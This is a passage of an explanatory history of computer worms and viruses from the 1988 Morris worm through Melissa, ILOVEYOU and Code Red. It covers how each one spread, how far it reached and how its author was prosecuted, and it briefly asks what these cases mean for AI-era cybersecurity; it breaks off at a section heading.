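# The internet worms and viruses of 1995 to 2001, and whether they hold lessons for AI cybersecurity

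## Viruses, worms and the unprotected computers of the 1990s

Between 1995 and 2001, a series of computer viruses and worms spread through homes, offices and web servers around the world. Concept, which spread inside Word documents, came first, followed by Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Nimda. The largest jammed mail systems and networks within days of release. They spread so well because computers then had almost no protection. People who work on AI security have recently revisited these attacks because language models can now write attack code and find software flaws, and the worms are a well-documented case of automated attacks on unprepared machines.

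### The basic terms

Malware is software written to do harm or to run without the owner's consent. A virus is malware that copies itself into files or disks and spreads when people open or share them. If someone runs an infected game from a borrowed floppy disk, the virus can write itself into other programs on their computer and spread further on the next disk they lend out. A worm sends copies of itself to other computers over a network, as a program released by a Cornell student did in November 1988.

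Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, traced both words to science fiction: "worm" to the tapeworm programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, and "virus" to stories by David Gerrold. People have never used the two terms consistently. Newspapers called the 1988 Internet worm a virus, and so did some of the experts who analyzed it.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make the software do something it should not. One of the vulnerabilities behind the 1988 outbreak was in finger, a small service that gave out information about a computer's users. Finger set aside 512 bytes of memory for each incoming request but did not check that the request would fit. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. The exploit for finger was a 536-byte request. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, where the computer had stored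 the location of the next instruction to run, and redirected the computer to commands inside the request. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. The patch for finger stopped overlong requests from writing past the memory set aside for them.

Denial of service means flooding a computer or network with traffic so that ordinary users cannot reach it. If thousands of machines request a shop's web page over and over, for example, customers cannot load it. Shackelford, in *What the world's first cyber attack has taught us about cybersecurity*, counts the 1988 worm as the first attack of this type, which stretches the term. Shackelford writes that the infected machines clogged the network partly by reporting back to a central server. Spafford found that the code for this signal was faulty and never sent anything; copies of the program overloaded the machines.

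### The Morris worm of November 1988

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at American universities, laboratories and military sites. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto it on 2 November that year. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from.

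The worm had four ways into a computer, including the finger flaw and sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most of these machines. Sendmail had a debugging mode that let a sender put a command where the recipient's address should go, and the receiving computer then ran the command. This was more a bad default, a setting that software arrives with, than a mistake in the code. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from MIT, noted that several people had told the developers at Berkeley that debugging was on by default. It was still on in the next Berkeley release and in the versions that Sun Microsystems sold.

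The worm also guessed passwords. It tried the account name, the account name backwards, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the computer's own dictionary file. Some sites told Spafford that these guesses quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Lastly, the worm used "trusted hosts", lists of computers whose users could log in without a password. Once it had infected one machine in a laboratory, it could usually get into the others on that machine's list this way.

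However it entered, the worm first installed a 99-line program, which fetched the rest of the worm's code from the machine that had sent it. The worm ran only on Sun-3 workstations and Digital's VAX computers.

The worm became notorious because of a miscalculation. Morris wanted only one copy on each computer, because many copies would slow the machine and reveal the worm. Each new copy therefore checked whether another was already running. But an administrator could have set up a fake "yes" to keep the worm out, so Morris had the program copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". The Second Circuit found that Morris had badly underestimated how often the same computer would be checked. One machine in the physics department at Chicago logged over 225 attempts in one night. If all of them had reached the check, one in seven would have left about thirty copies running.

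Spafford, working from the worm's reconstructed code, described the rule slightly differently, saying that one copy in seven never checked for others. Eichin and Rochlis also found that copies arriving within seconds of each other tended to fail to detect each other, and that a copy due to quit first completed a round of password guessing. On any of these accounts, copies built up on infected computers. A gateway computer at the University of Utah that would normally have had fewer than ten tasks waiting had a hundred within the hour.

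University programmers stopped the worm, working mostly through the night and largely by phone and email. The Berkeley group posted a first patch before six the next morning and patches for both software flaws that evening. Many sites had cut off their mail to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis judged this a serious mistake because the fixes were also being sent by mail, and some critical messages arrived as much as twenty hours late. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous warning from Harvard with instructions for blocking the worm, but the clogged network delayed it for more than a day.

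The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers is close to worthless. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, nobody made an official count because no one was responsible for making one. Someone reportedly took an estimate that the worm had hit a tenth of the machines at MIT and applied it to the whole internet. Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, recalls an even weaker basis for the figure, with guesses both that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached ten percent of them. Graham was at Harvard then and later founded a company with Morris, so he may be sympathetic to him, but he describes being present when the estimate was made. Nobody could check the figure afterwards because rebooting a computer removed the worm and every trace of it.

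A Harvard researcher who polled users over the network estimated that the worm affected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. That fits with Spafford's remark that it affected fewer than five percent of machines, and it is probably closer to the truth, though an email poll is also weak evidence. Later accounts give higher numbers. Shackelford writes of "tens of thousands" of systems, and Time magazine gives a figure of about 600,000, which is ten times the number of computers then on the internet.

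The estimates of financial loss were no more certain. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, and nearly all of the cost was staff time.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause loss. The Second Circuit ruled that his intent to enter the computers without permission was enough. After that ruling, worm authors could not defend themselves under that provision of the Act by arguing that they had miscalculated the damage.

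### CERT, and the trouble with patches

The other lasting result was the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. During the outbreak people had not known whom to call, and the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) credits an informal network of users and administrators with bringing it under control. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, wanted something more dependable. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1988, and the two agreed to start a response team there. DARPA (1988) announced CERT in December.

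Its core, the CERT Coordination Center, had five people, with over a hundred outside specialists on call. Its job was to pass on warnings, collect reports of vulnerabilities and help get them fixed. It could make recommendations but not give orders, and at first it covered only the research internet. Spafford worried that other networks would need their own teams and that the teams might become rivals. The model later spread widely, and CERT's advisories became a standard source on the worms of the following decade.

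CERT could publish a warning, but somebody still had to install the patch. GAO had already found that this did not always happen, even on a network run by computer scientists. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. In the weeks after the worm, intruders used that flaw to get into the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where the maker of some of the computers had not yet supplied a fix, and into the Mitre Corporation, where staff had patched many machines but missed one. A large manufacturer told GAO that a single flaw could require a dozen different patches and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Publishing a patch also showed intruders where the flaw was, so administrators had to install it before intruders could exploit the flaw.

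### Why the computers of 1995 to 2001 were open

By the mid-1990s computer scientists were a small minority of internet users. GAO counted about 200 host computers in 1982 and just over 60,000 at the start of 1989. The Internet Domain Survey, a twice-yearly count of machines with an internet name, found roughly 5 million in January 1995 and about 110 million in January 2001. Estimates of the number of users in 1995 range from 16 million to over 40 million, depending on the source and its definition of use, while those for 2001 cluster around half a billion. Most of the newcomers were households and offices. In 1988 GAO had complained of system managers who did the job part-time. A family with a PC had no system manager, and the computer kept the settings it came with.

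Most of those computers ran Microsoft Windows, and home computers usually had Windows 95 or Windows 98. Neither put a real barrier between the user and the system, so any program could read, change or delete any file on the disk, including Windows' own files. The password box at start-up mainly selected a user's settings, and pressing Escape dismissed it. In *Computer-Communications Security Risks*, written testimony to a House subcommittee after Melissa, Neumann (1999) said the fundamental reason Melissa could copy itself so easily was that the most widely used operating system on the internet had no internal compartments.

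That is right about Windows 95 and 98, but it explains less than Neumann suggests. Windows NT, which Microsoft sold to businesses, did have separate accounts and file permissions, but they would not have helped much against malware that arrived by email. Such a program runs with the permissions of whoever opens it, and an ordinary office worker can read the office address book and email the people in it.

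The more telling weaknesses were features meant for convenience. Word and Excel documents could contain macros, small programs for chores such as filling in a form letter, and macros with certain names ran as soon as someone opened the document. Word 97 showed a warning first, but users could tick a box to stop it from appearing again. Windows 98 came with a component that ran script files, which are programs in plain text, when a user double-clicked them. Very few home users had ever written a script or needed to run one.

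Windows also hid the extension, the last part of a file's name, which shows what kind of file it is. A script named "letter.txt.vbs" therefore appeared as "letter.txt" and looked like a harmless text file, a trick ILOVEYOU used in 2000. Once running, a script could take control of Outlook, Microsoft's mail program for offices, because Microsoft had built it so that other programs could operate it. This let a company's sales software send out invoices automatically, but any script could use the same commands to read the address book and mail everyone in it without the user's approval. The mail system did not check that a message came from the named sender, a gap that Neumann also blamed for Melissa's spread. In this case the name was usually genuine, which made things worse because the message really did come from a colleague's computer.

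These features all worked as their designers had intended, so none was a vulnerability in the strict sense. A patch that removed the danger would also have removed something customers used. Neumann described Melissa as the product of combinations of features that seemed desirable individually.

Many servers ran software that their owners did not know about. Windows 2000 Server installed Microsoft's web server by default, so offices that only wanted to share files or printers also got a web server that accepted requests from the whole internet. Owners who did not know it was there did not patch it, which left their machines open to Code Red in 2001.

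A firewall is a filter that blocks unwanted connections from outside. Furnell and Spafford recalled thirty years later that the internet of 1988 had almost none. By the late 1990s most large companies had one, but it had to let through mail and web traffic, the two channels the worms used most. Windows 95 and 98 did not include a firewall.

This had mattered less for a home computer with a dial-up connection, which was online for perhaps an hour in the evening, usually at a different address each time. Cable and DSL connections changed that around the turn of the century. By 2001 millions of American homes had computers that stayed online day and night, unattended and with no firewall.

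Owners also had to download patches themselves. Windows 98 had a link to a Microsoft web page that offered updates, but users had to remember to visit it. Over a 56-kilobit modem, a 30-megabyte bundle of fixes took more than an hour to download even at full speed, and nobody could use the phone in the meantime. Professionals were hardly better off. Neumann told the House subcommittee that administrators were expected to keep up with a "massive flow of security patches" for software whose inner workings they could not examine.

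These weaknesses mattered more because so many computers shared them. A monoculture is a population of computers so alike that one exploit works on nearly all of them. Neumann thought relying on one maker's products was extremely dangerous and wanted a deliberate mixture, by analogy with biodiversity. Spafford had argued against such variety after 1988, saying that incompatible systems would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help in an emergency.

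The Morris worm of 1988 infected only Sun and VAX machines, so the variety of computers limited its spread. Programmers at a handful of universities could write fixes for everyone because they all knew the same software and could read its source code. The Windows computers of 1999 were far more alike than the machines of 1988, which helped attackers, but defenders had lost most of the benefit of uniformity. Microsoft kept the source code to itself, so outside experts could warn people and suggest workarounds but could not repair the software.

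### Email worms and network worms

The malware of the period exploited this situation in two ways. Email worms mailed themselves out and usually needed the recipient to open an attachment. Network worms broke into other computers through a vulnerability, without any action by a user. Neumann made the same distinction in 1999 between Melissa, which spread when people opened it, and the worm of 1988, which spread without their help. Newspapers called both kinds viruses, and Melissa was both a macro virus and an email worm, since it copied itself into Word documents and mailed itself out.

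Email worms and network worms spread at different speeds and require different defenses. An email worm spreads when people read their mail, so it follows the working day around the world, and a warning that reaches them in time can slow it down. If it uses only features that work as intended, patches do little against it, and the remedy is to change the default settings or filter the mail. A network worm needs no action from users, so it spreads as well at night as during the day, and warning ordinary users does not help. Its speed depends on how quickly it can find vulnerable machines and how much traffic the network can carry. But it relies on a particular mistake in a particular program, and a computer with the patch installed is immune to it. Nimda, in September 2001, spread by both routes at once.

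## Macro viruses and email worms, 1995 to 2000

The email worms of 1999 and 2000 grew out of viruses that infected Word documents and spread when people shared them. Before 1995, viruses infected only programs or the start-up area of a disk, so people could open a letter or a report without risk. In the summer of 1995, a virus called Concept began spreading through Word documents, which made opening them risky.

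### Concept and the macro viruses

The antivirus researcher Muttik (1999) recounts in *Throwback Thursday* that people had known long before Concept that a macro could copy itself between files in the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. But Lotus macros could reach files only through the menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on screen. Word and Excel macros could work out of sight. Joel McNamara wrote demonstration viruses for both Word and Excel in December 1994, and Concept appeared about half a year later.

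Macro viruses used two features of Word, according to CIAC's *Macro Virus Update* (1998), a bulletin from the US Energy Department's computer incident team. A macro named AutoOpen ran whenever someone opened the document containing it. A macro with the same name as a menu command, such as FileSaveAs, replaced that command.

When a user opened a document infected with Concept, the virus copied itself into Normal.dot, the template that Word loads at startup. It also replaced the Save As command with one that added the virus to any document the user saved that way. Word 6 and Word 95 allowed macros only in templates, so Concept saved the document as a template but gave it an ordinary document's name. The user then passed the file on by floppy disk, office network or email, and opening it infected the next reader's copy of Word.

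Concept did no deliberate damage. One of its macros was named Payload, the usual term for the harmful part of a virus, but it contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. Someone with very little skill could have rewritten it to delete files.

Microsoft unwittingly helped to spread Concept on a CD-ROM that it sent to hardware manufacturers for testing, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. The Independent's *Following the wrong script* repeats an industry rumour that a Microsoft contractor wrote the virus. Microsoft never confirmed this, and the article offers little support beyond the CD-ROM and the remark that the company employed a lot of bright people who liked to show off.

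In September 1995 Microsoft said that fewer than 0.5 percent of the Word users who called for help had reported the virus. This was weak evidence of how far it had spread, because antivirus software did not yet detect it and many users would not have known they had it. Four years later, Muttik wrote that it had soon become the most widespread virus ever.

Others copied the method quickly. CIAC counted more than 1,000 macro viruses and variants by January 1998, and Muttik about 5,000 by September 1999. CIAC attributed the growth to people exchanging documents much more often than programs, and to macro viruses being easy to write and alter. Wazzu, for example, was a page of simple, unencrypted code that moved words around in a document at random and sometimes inserted its own name. Everyone who caught it received a readable copy that they could change, and at least 100 variants followed.

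Microsoft's first remedy was a free add-on that warned users when a document contained macros. It worked only if they opened the document through Word's File menu, so anyone who double-clicked a file got no warning. It also could not distinguish a virus from a legitimate macro, so users had to decide for themselves. Later versions of Word had the warning built in but still left that decision to users.

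### CIH, or "Chernobyl"

CIH was a more traditional virus that infected programs, but its payload was far more destructive. Chen Ing-hau, a student at the Tatung Institute of Technology in Taiwan, wrote it in 1998, and its name is his initials. It was only about a kilobyte long. According to the antivirus company Kaspersky, it stayed in the computer's memory after someone ran an infected program and infected other programs as the user opened them. CIH could split itself into pieces to fit into unused gaps in Windows program files, so an infected file stayed the same size and checking its size would not reveal the infection.

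The virus could not send itself to other computers, so it spread when people shared infected programs. It was discovered in Taiwan in June 1998, and within a week it had turned up in Austria, Australia, Israel and Britain. About a month later, game sites in the United States were accidentally offering infected files for download.

The most common version did nothing noticeable until 26 April, when it overwrote data on the hard disks and tried to fill the BIOS chip with garbage. The BIOS holds the instructions a computer runs when it starts up, so a machine that lost them would not start. The BIOS attack worked only if the circuit board allowed programs to write to the chip. Some boards had a switch to prevent that, but on certain models the switch had no effect. Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* says that the BIOS attack succeeded mainly on boards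 with certain Intel chipsets, and that the owner then needed a replacement chip.

Neumann's complaint that Windows had no internal compartments applies much better to CIH than to Melissa. CIH ran only on Windows 95 and 98, where it could enter the processor's most privileged mode and write directly to the hardware.

The date was also the anniversary of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which gave the virus its other name. Kaspersky thinks this was a coincidence, since Chen had released the first version on 26 April 1998.

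The payload went off around the world on Monday 26 April 1999. CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia*, an Associated Press report from the following day, puts the number of damaged computers at about 300,000 each in Turkey and South Korea. By midday on Monday, CERT knew of only 70 in the United States, where most users seemed to have up-to-date antivirus programs. A Turkish engineer told the Associated Press that there had been warnings but nobody had taken notice.

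These national figures were rough. A South Korean vice minister estimated that the virus had hit nearly 4 percent of the country's computers, while industry officials said it might be up to 15 percent, or over a million machines. BetaNews' *Chernobyl Virus Author Arrested In Taiwan* (2000) cites government reports of a quarter of a million. Kaspersky puts the worldwide total at about half a million, which is less than the first reports from Turkey and South Korea combined. The Taipei Times (2000) puts it at over 700,000. A reasonable worldwide estimate is several hundred thousand.

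### Happy99 hitches a ride on email

While CIH was still waiting for its date, a less harmful program showed that malware could send itself by email. CERT began to receive reports of Happy99 around 20 January 1999. It was a Trojan horse, a program that pretends to be something else. Users who opened the attachment saw a fireworks display with a New Year greeting. Meanwhile, as CERT/CC's *Happy99.exe Trojan Horse* (1999) describes, the program altered the Windows file that handled internet connections. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center.)

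After that, whenever the user sent an email or posted to an online discussion group, Happy99 sent a second message to the same destination with a copy of itself attached. It kept a list of recipients to avoid sending them another copy. CERT/CC advised victims to warn everyone on the list.

Happy99 could spread only as fast as its victims sent messages. But it always arrived just after a real message from someone the recipient knew, so the attachment looked like something the sender had forgotten to include.

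### Melissa, step by step

Like Concept, Melissa was a macro virus that infected Word documents, but it spread much faster because it emailed itself. CERT/CC began receiving reports of it at about 2 p.m. US Eastern time on Friday 26 March 1999, and soon published an analysis of what it did on an infected machine (CERT/CC, 1999).

The victim received an email with the subject "Important Message From", followed by the sender's full name. The text read "Here is that document you asked for ... don't show anyone else ;-)". The attached Word document listed pornographic websites. It also gave passwords for them, according to *Melissa Macro Virus* (Vatis, 1999), testimony by the head of the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC).

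Melissa did nothing until the recipient opened the document. If Word's macro warning was on, the user could then refuse to run the macros and stay safe. Vatis told Congress that the warning protected many computers. If the user allowed the macros, or had switched the warning off earlier, Melissa's macro ran immediately.

The macro first lowered Word's security setting so that the warning would not appear again. It then checked the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, for a marker from an earlier run. If it found none, it used Outlook to send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read. It left the marker afterward, which normally kept it from mailing again from that machine. Finally, it copied itself into Normal.dot, as Concept had done, and began to infect the user's other documents.

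Because Melissa infected other documents, it could leak confidential files even though it had no code for stealing them. If an infected user later gave a colleague a draft contract and the colleague opened it, Melissa could mail the contract to 50 of the colleague's contacts. As a joke, the macro also typed a Scrabble player's boast from *The Simpsons* into the open document if it ran at a minute that matched the day of the month, such as 10:26 on the 26th.

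Melissa could mail itself only from a computer with Outlook installed, but the victim could read the message in any mail program. On a Macintosh, the virus could infect documents but not mail them. Because Melissa needed someone to open it, CERT/CC (1999) declined to call it a worm in its FAQ.

Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organizations by Monday 29 March, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999), subcommittee testimony given in April and based on CERT's reports. Vatis, testifying to the same subcommittee that day, gave lower CERT figures for a later date, 81,285 machines at 233 organizations by 12 April. Neither witness explained the difference. Both figures count only what organizations chose to report, so they probably miss most homes and many companies. Federal and state prosecutors later put the number at more than one million personal computers,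 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999). The true figure was probably well over 100,000, but it is hard to say by how much.

One company with 500 employees received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, about twelve per second. If every employee had opened the document and every machine had mailed it to 50 colleagues, the machines would have sent 25,000 copies. Much of the rest probably came from additional address books and from mailing lists, since a message sent to a list went to everyone on it.

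Melissa's timing helped the defenders. It started on a Friday afternoon, and the FBI's center sent its first warning just after midnight and a press release on Sunday, before most people returned to their work email. GAO noted press reports that organizations which had trained and warned their staff fared much better than others.

### How few people need to open it

Melissa could spread even if few recipients opened the document and let its macro run. If each infected machine mails 50 people and a share *p* of them do this, each infection causes 50*p* new infections on average. The outbreak grows if 50*p* is greater than 1, so *p* only has to be above 1/50, or 2 percent.

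If *p* is 1 percent, each infection causes half a new one on average. A hundred infected machines then lead to 50 more, then 25, for a total of about 200 before the outbreak dies out. If *p* is 4 percent, 48 of every 50 recipients leave the document unopened, but the number of new infections still doubles with every round of mail. At 10 percent, each infection causes five more, and a single machine leads to a total of 97,656 infections after seven rounds. That is close to CERT's count by the Monday, but it does not show that one reader in ten opened Melissa, because nobody knows how many rounds there were or how many machines were infected at the start.

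These are averages, and an outbreak can also die out by chance. With *p* at 4 percent, the first machine has a 13 percent chance of infecting no others, and about one in five outbreaks that start from a single machine will die out. Starting with ten machines removes practically all of that risk.

The calculation leaves out several things that slow a real outbreak. It treats all 50 recipients as new people, but colleagues have each other in their address books, so many copies go to people who already have the virus or have deleted it. In a company with a shared directory, every infected machine would mail the same first 50 names. Mail servers can also filter out the messages, and fewer people open them after hearing a warning. Some recipients could not pass Melissa on by email because they lacked Outlook or a recent version of Word.

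Mailing lists have the opposite effect, since one entry may stand for hundreds of people. This calculation is therefore more useful for estimating the first hours of an outbreak than its final size. It also suggests why removing the limit of 50 would matter, since a worm that mailed itself to 200 contacts would need only one recipient in 200 to open it to keep spreading.

### ExploreZip answers the mail

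ExploreZip, which appeared in June 1999, was more destructive than Melissa, and its emails were more convincing. It replied to new mail on infected computers. According to CERT/CC (1999), the reply promised a proper response soon and asked the recipient to look at some "zipped docs" in the meantime. The attachment was a program, but some mail programs displayed it with the icon of WinZip, a popular tool for compressing files. When the recipient opened it, a fake error message suggested that the file was damaged.

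In the background, the program emptied Word, Excel, PowerPoint and source code files on the computer's own disks and on any network drives it could write to. The files kept their names but had a length of zero.

ExploreZip could also spread without email. It searched the office network for shared folders that contained a Windows start-up file, copied itself into them and changed the start-up file so that the other computer would run the copy without anyone there opening anything. CERT/CC had first classified ExploreZip as a Trojan horse and added this finding a few days later. This method of spreading made cleanup difficult, because an infected neighbouring machine could reinfect a cleaned computer straight away. Administrators had to close the shared folders until they had cleaned every machine.

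ExploreZip was partly like a network worm because it could spread through folders that people had left open to their colleagues, but it did not need a vulnerability to do so. NIPC's *Explorer Zip Worm* (1999) reported damage to files on tens of thousands of systems at several major US companies.

### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU, or the "Love Bug", appeared in Asia on 4 May 2000. It arrived in an email that asked the recipient to check an attached love letter. The attachment was a script whose name ended in ".TXT.VBS", so it looked like a text file when the last extension was hidden.

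The script saved copies of itself on the computer and set Windows to run them at every startup. It then used Outlook to mail itself to every entry in every address book, whereas Melissa had stopped after 50. If the victim used mIRC, a popular chat program, the script also set it to send the worm to people in the same channels.

Next the worm went through the files on the computer's disks and network drives. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000), it replaced JPEG pictures, other scripts and some web files with copies of itself, which made the originals difficult or impossible to recover. It hid MP3 music files rather than replacing them, and put a copy of itself with a similar name next to each one.

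Many accounts misreported what the worm did to music and video files. Tully (2000), in *Experts Brief U.S. Congress On Computer Virus*, wrote that it destroyed sound files, and GAO's witness, Rhodes (2000), in *Information Security*, included music and video among the files it overwrote or replaced. CERT/CC's list includes no video formats, and the worm hid music files, which owners could get back by making them visible again.

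The replaced files could also spread the worm. A picture called "beach.jpg" became "beach.jpg.vbs", but it still looked like a picture because the ".vbs" was hidden. Anyone who double-clicked it ran the worm again. If the file was on a shared drive, a colleague could open it and infect a clean computer.

Finally, the worm tried to steal passwords. It changed the start page of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to one of four addresses that offered a second program for download. Once downloaded, that program was set to run the next time the computer started and collect passwords. Rhodes said the internet accounts set up to receive the passwords were reportedly no longer working by early Friday, so this part of the attack probably did not last much longer than a day.

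ILOVEYOU spread much faster than Melissa. By 2 p.m. US Eastern time on the first day, CERT had reports of more than 300,000 affected systems at more than 250 sites. By 6 p.m., according to Rhodes, the number was above 420,000. In an update four days later, CERT/CC (2000) reported more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites, so most of them had already been reported on the first day.

Like the numbers for Melissa, these depend on who contacted CERT. The 300,000 systems average roughly 1,200 per site, which suggests that large organizations did much of the reporting. Some may have counted every computer on a disrupted network, including those where nobody had opened the attachment. The numbers mostly leave out households with a single infected PC.

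Rhodes said the worm spread faster because it arrived during the working week and mailed itself to the whole address book. Warnings were also late. CERT/CC did not post its advisory until about 9:30 that evening, after people in Asia and Europe had finished a full working day.

Many mail servers blocked messages with the subject "ILOVEYOU", but these filters were of limited help because the worm was a plain-text script that anyone who received it could edit. By the weekend, the US Defense Department had identified at least 14 variants. One had the subject "fwd: Joke", one was disguised as a receipt for a purchase, and one was disguised as a virus alert and overwrote important system files.

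### Why a familiar name mattered more than a software flaw

Melissa and ILOVEYOU did not need a new vulnerability, as CERT/CC noted in Melissa's case. On the day ILOVEYOU appeared, Levy (2000) wrote on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that the worm would not normally belong there because it "exploits no new flaws". Melissa used macros that were working as Microsoft had designed them, although Vatis said it exploited a "known vulnerability" in Microsoft's macro language.

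The worms depended on someone opening an attachment, and a familiar sender made that much more likely. Users had learned to be wary of files from strangers, but this did not help against Happy99, which followed a genuine message, or Melissa, which put a colleague's full name in the subject line. ExploreZip was even harder to suspect because it replied to a message the recipient had sent. CERT/CC expected most recipients of ILOVEYOU to recognize the sender, and it told them not to run emailed scripts from anyone unless they already knew where the code came from.

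Suppose that *p*, the chance that a recipient opens a strange document, is 1 percent when it comes from an unknown address and 5 percent when it comes from a colleague. With 50 recipients, a worm sent from unknown addresses dies out, while one sent from colleagues' addresses multiplies by two and a half with every round. These percentages are invented, but even a little extra trust can determine whether there is an outbreak.

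The worms depended both on recipients' trust and on default settings that let a document or script control the mail program. If Windows had opened the ILOVEYOU attachment as plain text, the recipient would only have seen a page of code. SirCam and Klez were still spreading through email attachments in 2001 and 2002.

### What happened to the authors

At first, many people thought a virus writer known as VicodinES had released Melissa from an America Online account. After a tip from America Online, investigators concluded that someone else had stolen the account, and on 2 April 1999 they arrested David L. Smith of Aberdeen Township, New Jersey. GAO thought investigators might never have identified him without the company's help.

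Smith pleaded guilty to state and federal charges in December 1999. The state charges alone carried up to 40 years in prison. In the federal plea, both sides agreed that the damage was above $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Melissa' Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison*. The federal offence required that he had caused damage intentionally, a point Morris had raised unsuccessfully in his appeal. Because Smith pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove that intent at trial.

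A federal court sentenced Melissa's creator to 20 months in prison on 1 May 2002 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison*, 2002). The sentence also included a $5,000 fine, 100 hours of community service and three years of supervised release (Granito, *Melissa virus creator gets reduced prison sentence*). Two days later, under a plea deal, a state judge sentenced him to ten years but let that term end with the federal one (CBS News, *'Melissa' Creator Gets 2nd Jail Term*).

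The main suspect in the ILOVEYOU case was Onel de Guzman, a former student at AMA Computer College in the Philippines. The country had no law against releasing malware, so investigators tried to use a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords. That same month a senior justice official ruled that the law did not cover computer crimes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reported. In his memorandum, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, he pointed out that the law did not deal with computer hacking anywhere.

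The E-Commerce Act had been before the Philippine Congress for four years, according to Cutler (2000) in *Philippines / Cyber Law*. President Joseph Estrada signed it in June 2000, about six weeks after the Love Bug outbreak. It set a three-year jail term and a minimum fine worth about $2,350 for hackers, but it was not retroactive, as E-Commerce Times' *‘Love Bug’ Suspect To Be Charged* noted, so prosecutors went back to the access devices law.

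Prosecutors dropped all charges against de Guzman on 21 August. The usual explanation is that no law covered the offence, but CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reports that the justice department also found some of the evidence insufficient. De Guzman had acknowledged that he might have released the worm by accident, but at the time he refused to say whether he had written it. The National Bureau of Investigation was still pursuing him in court a year after the outbreak, according to The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001).

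Taiwan did not at first prosecute Chen, the author of CIH, because no victim had complained. His college had given him a demerit in April 1998, when the virus began to damage a data system shared between colleges. The dean said in the Los Angeles Times article *Taiwan College Says Ex-Student Wrote Virus* that the college did not punish him more severely because he had warned other students not to spread it. According to BetaNews, military authorities questioned Chen in April 1999, during his compulsory service, but prosecutors did not charge him because nobody in Turkey, South Korea or anywhere else had filed a formal complaint. When the virus struck again in April 2000, a Taiwanese student lost the contents of a hard disk and filed a complaint. Police detained Chen that September, and according to the Taipei Times he faced up to three years in prison or a fine of NT$30,000.

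## Network worms that needed no user, 2001 to 2003

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected several hundred thousand computers in less than a day without anyone opening an attachment. It spread by scanning, or trying many network addresses to find computers with a particular vulnerability. Other network worms followed, including Nimda and, in January 2003, Slammer, which reached most of its victims within ten minutes. Before each of these three worms appeared, Microsoft had released patches for the flaws that the worm used.

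### Code Red

Code Red attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. IIS included a component for searching a site's documents, which did not check the length of certain requests. An outsider could therefore take over the computer by sending an overlong request, as with the finger program in 1988. The security company eEye found the vulnerability, and Microsoft (2001) published a warning and a patch on 18 June 2001.

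Turning off the search service did not protect a server, because the faulty code ran before IIS needed the service. The code also ran before IIS checked the visitor's permissions, and exploiting it gave an intruder complete control of the machine. Owners who could not install the patch could disconnect the component from the web server, but Windows reconnected it whenever someone added or removed an unrelated Windows component, leaving the server vulnerable again.

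The Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. That day Ken Eichman, a security engineer at the Chemical Abstracts Service, noticed 611 attacks from 27 computers, according to *The Code Red Worm*, a column in Communications of the ACM. Two eEye programmers analysed the worm and named it partly after the soft drink that kept them awake and partly after the message "Hacked by Chinese", which it left on some websites.

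Each copy of the worm ran about a hundred tasks at once, and nearly all of them tried to infect machines at addresses produced by a random number generator. The generator calculated its numbers from a starting value, called a seed. The worm's author had fixed the seeds, so every copy went through the same lists of addresses in the same order. New copies therefore spent their time on machines that earlier copies had already attacked, and the worm spread slowly. It stayed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the machine's address was still on the list and the next copy to reach it usually infected it again.

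A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Each copy now used a different seed and so tried different addresses. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 machines a minute.

Some people blamed eEye, which had published its analysis of the first version on the Bugtraq mailing list on 18 July. The timing fits, but the worm's author could have noticed how slowly it was spreading and found the mistake without help.

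Accounts differ on whether the corrected version still defaced websites. Moore and colleagues write that it did on some machines, while CERT/CC (2001) found that it did not. This version could not infect routers, modems or printers, but some of them had small built-in web servers and crashed or restarted when they received the worm's unusual request.

### The planned flood against the White House

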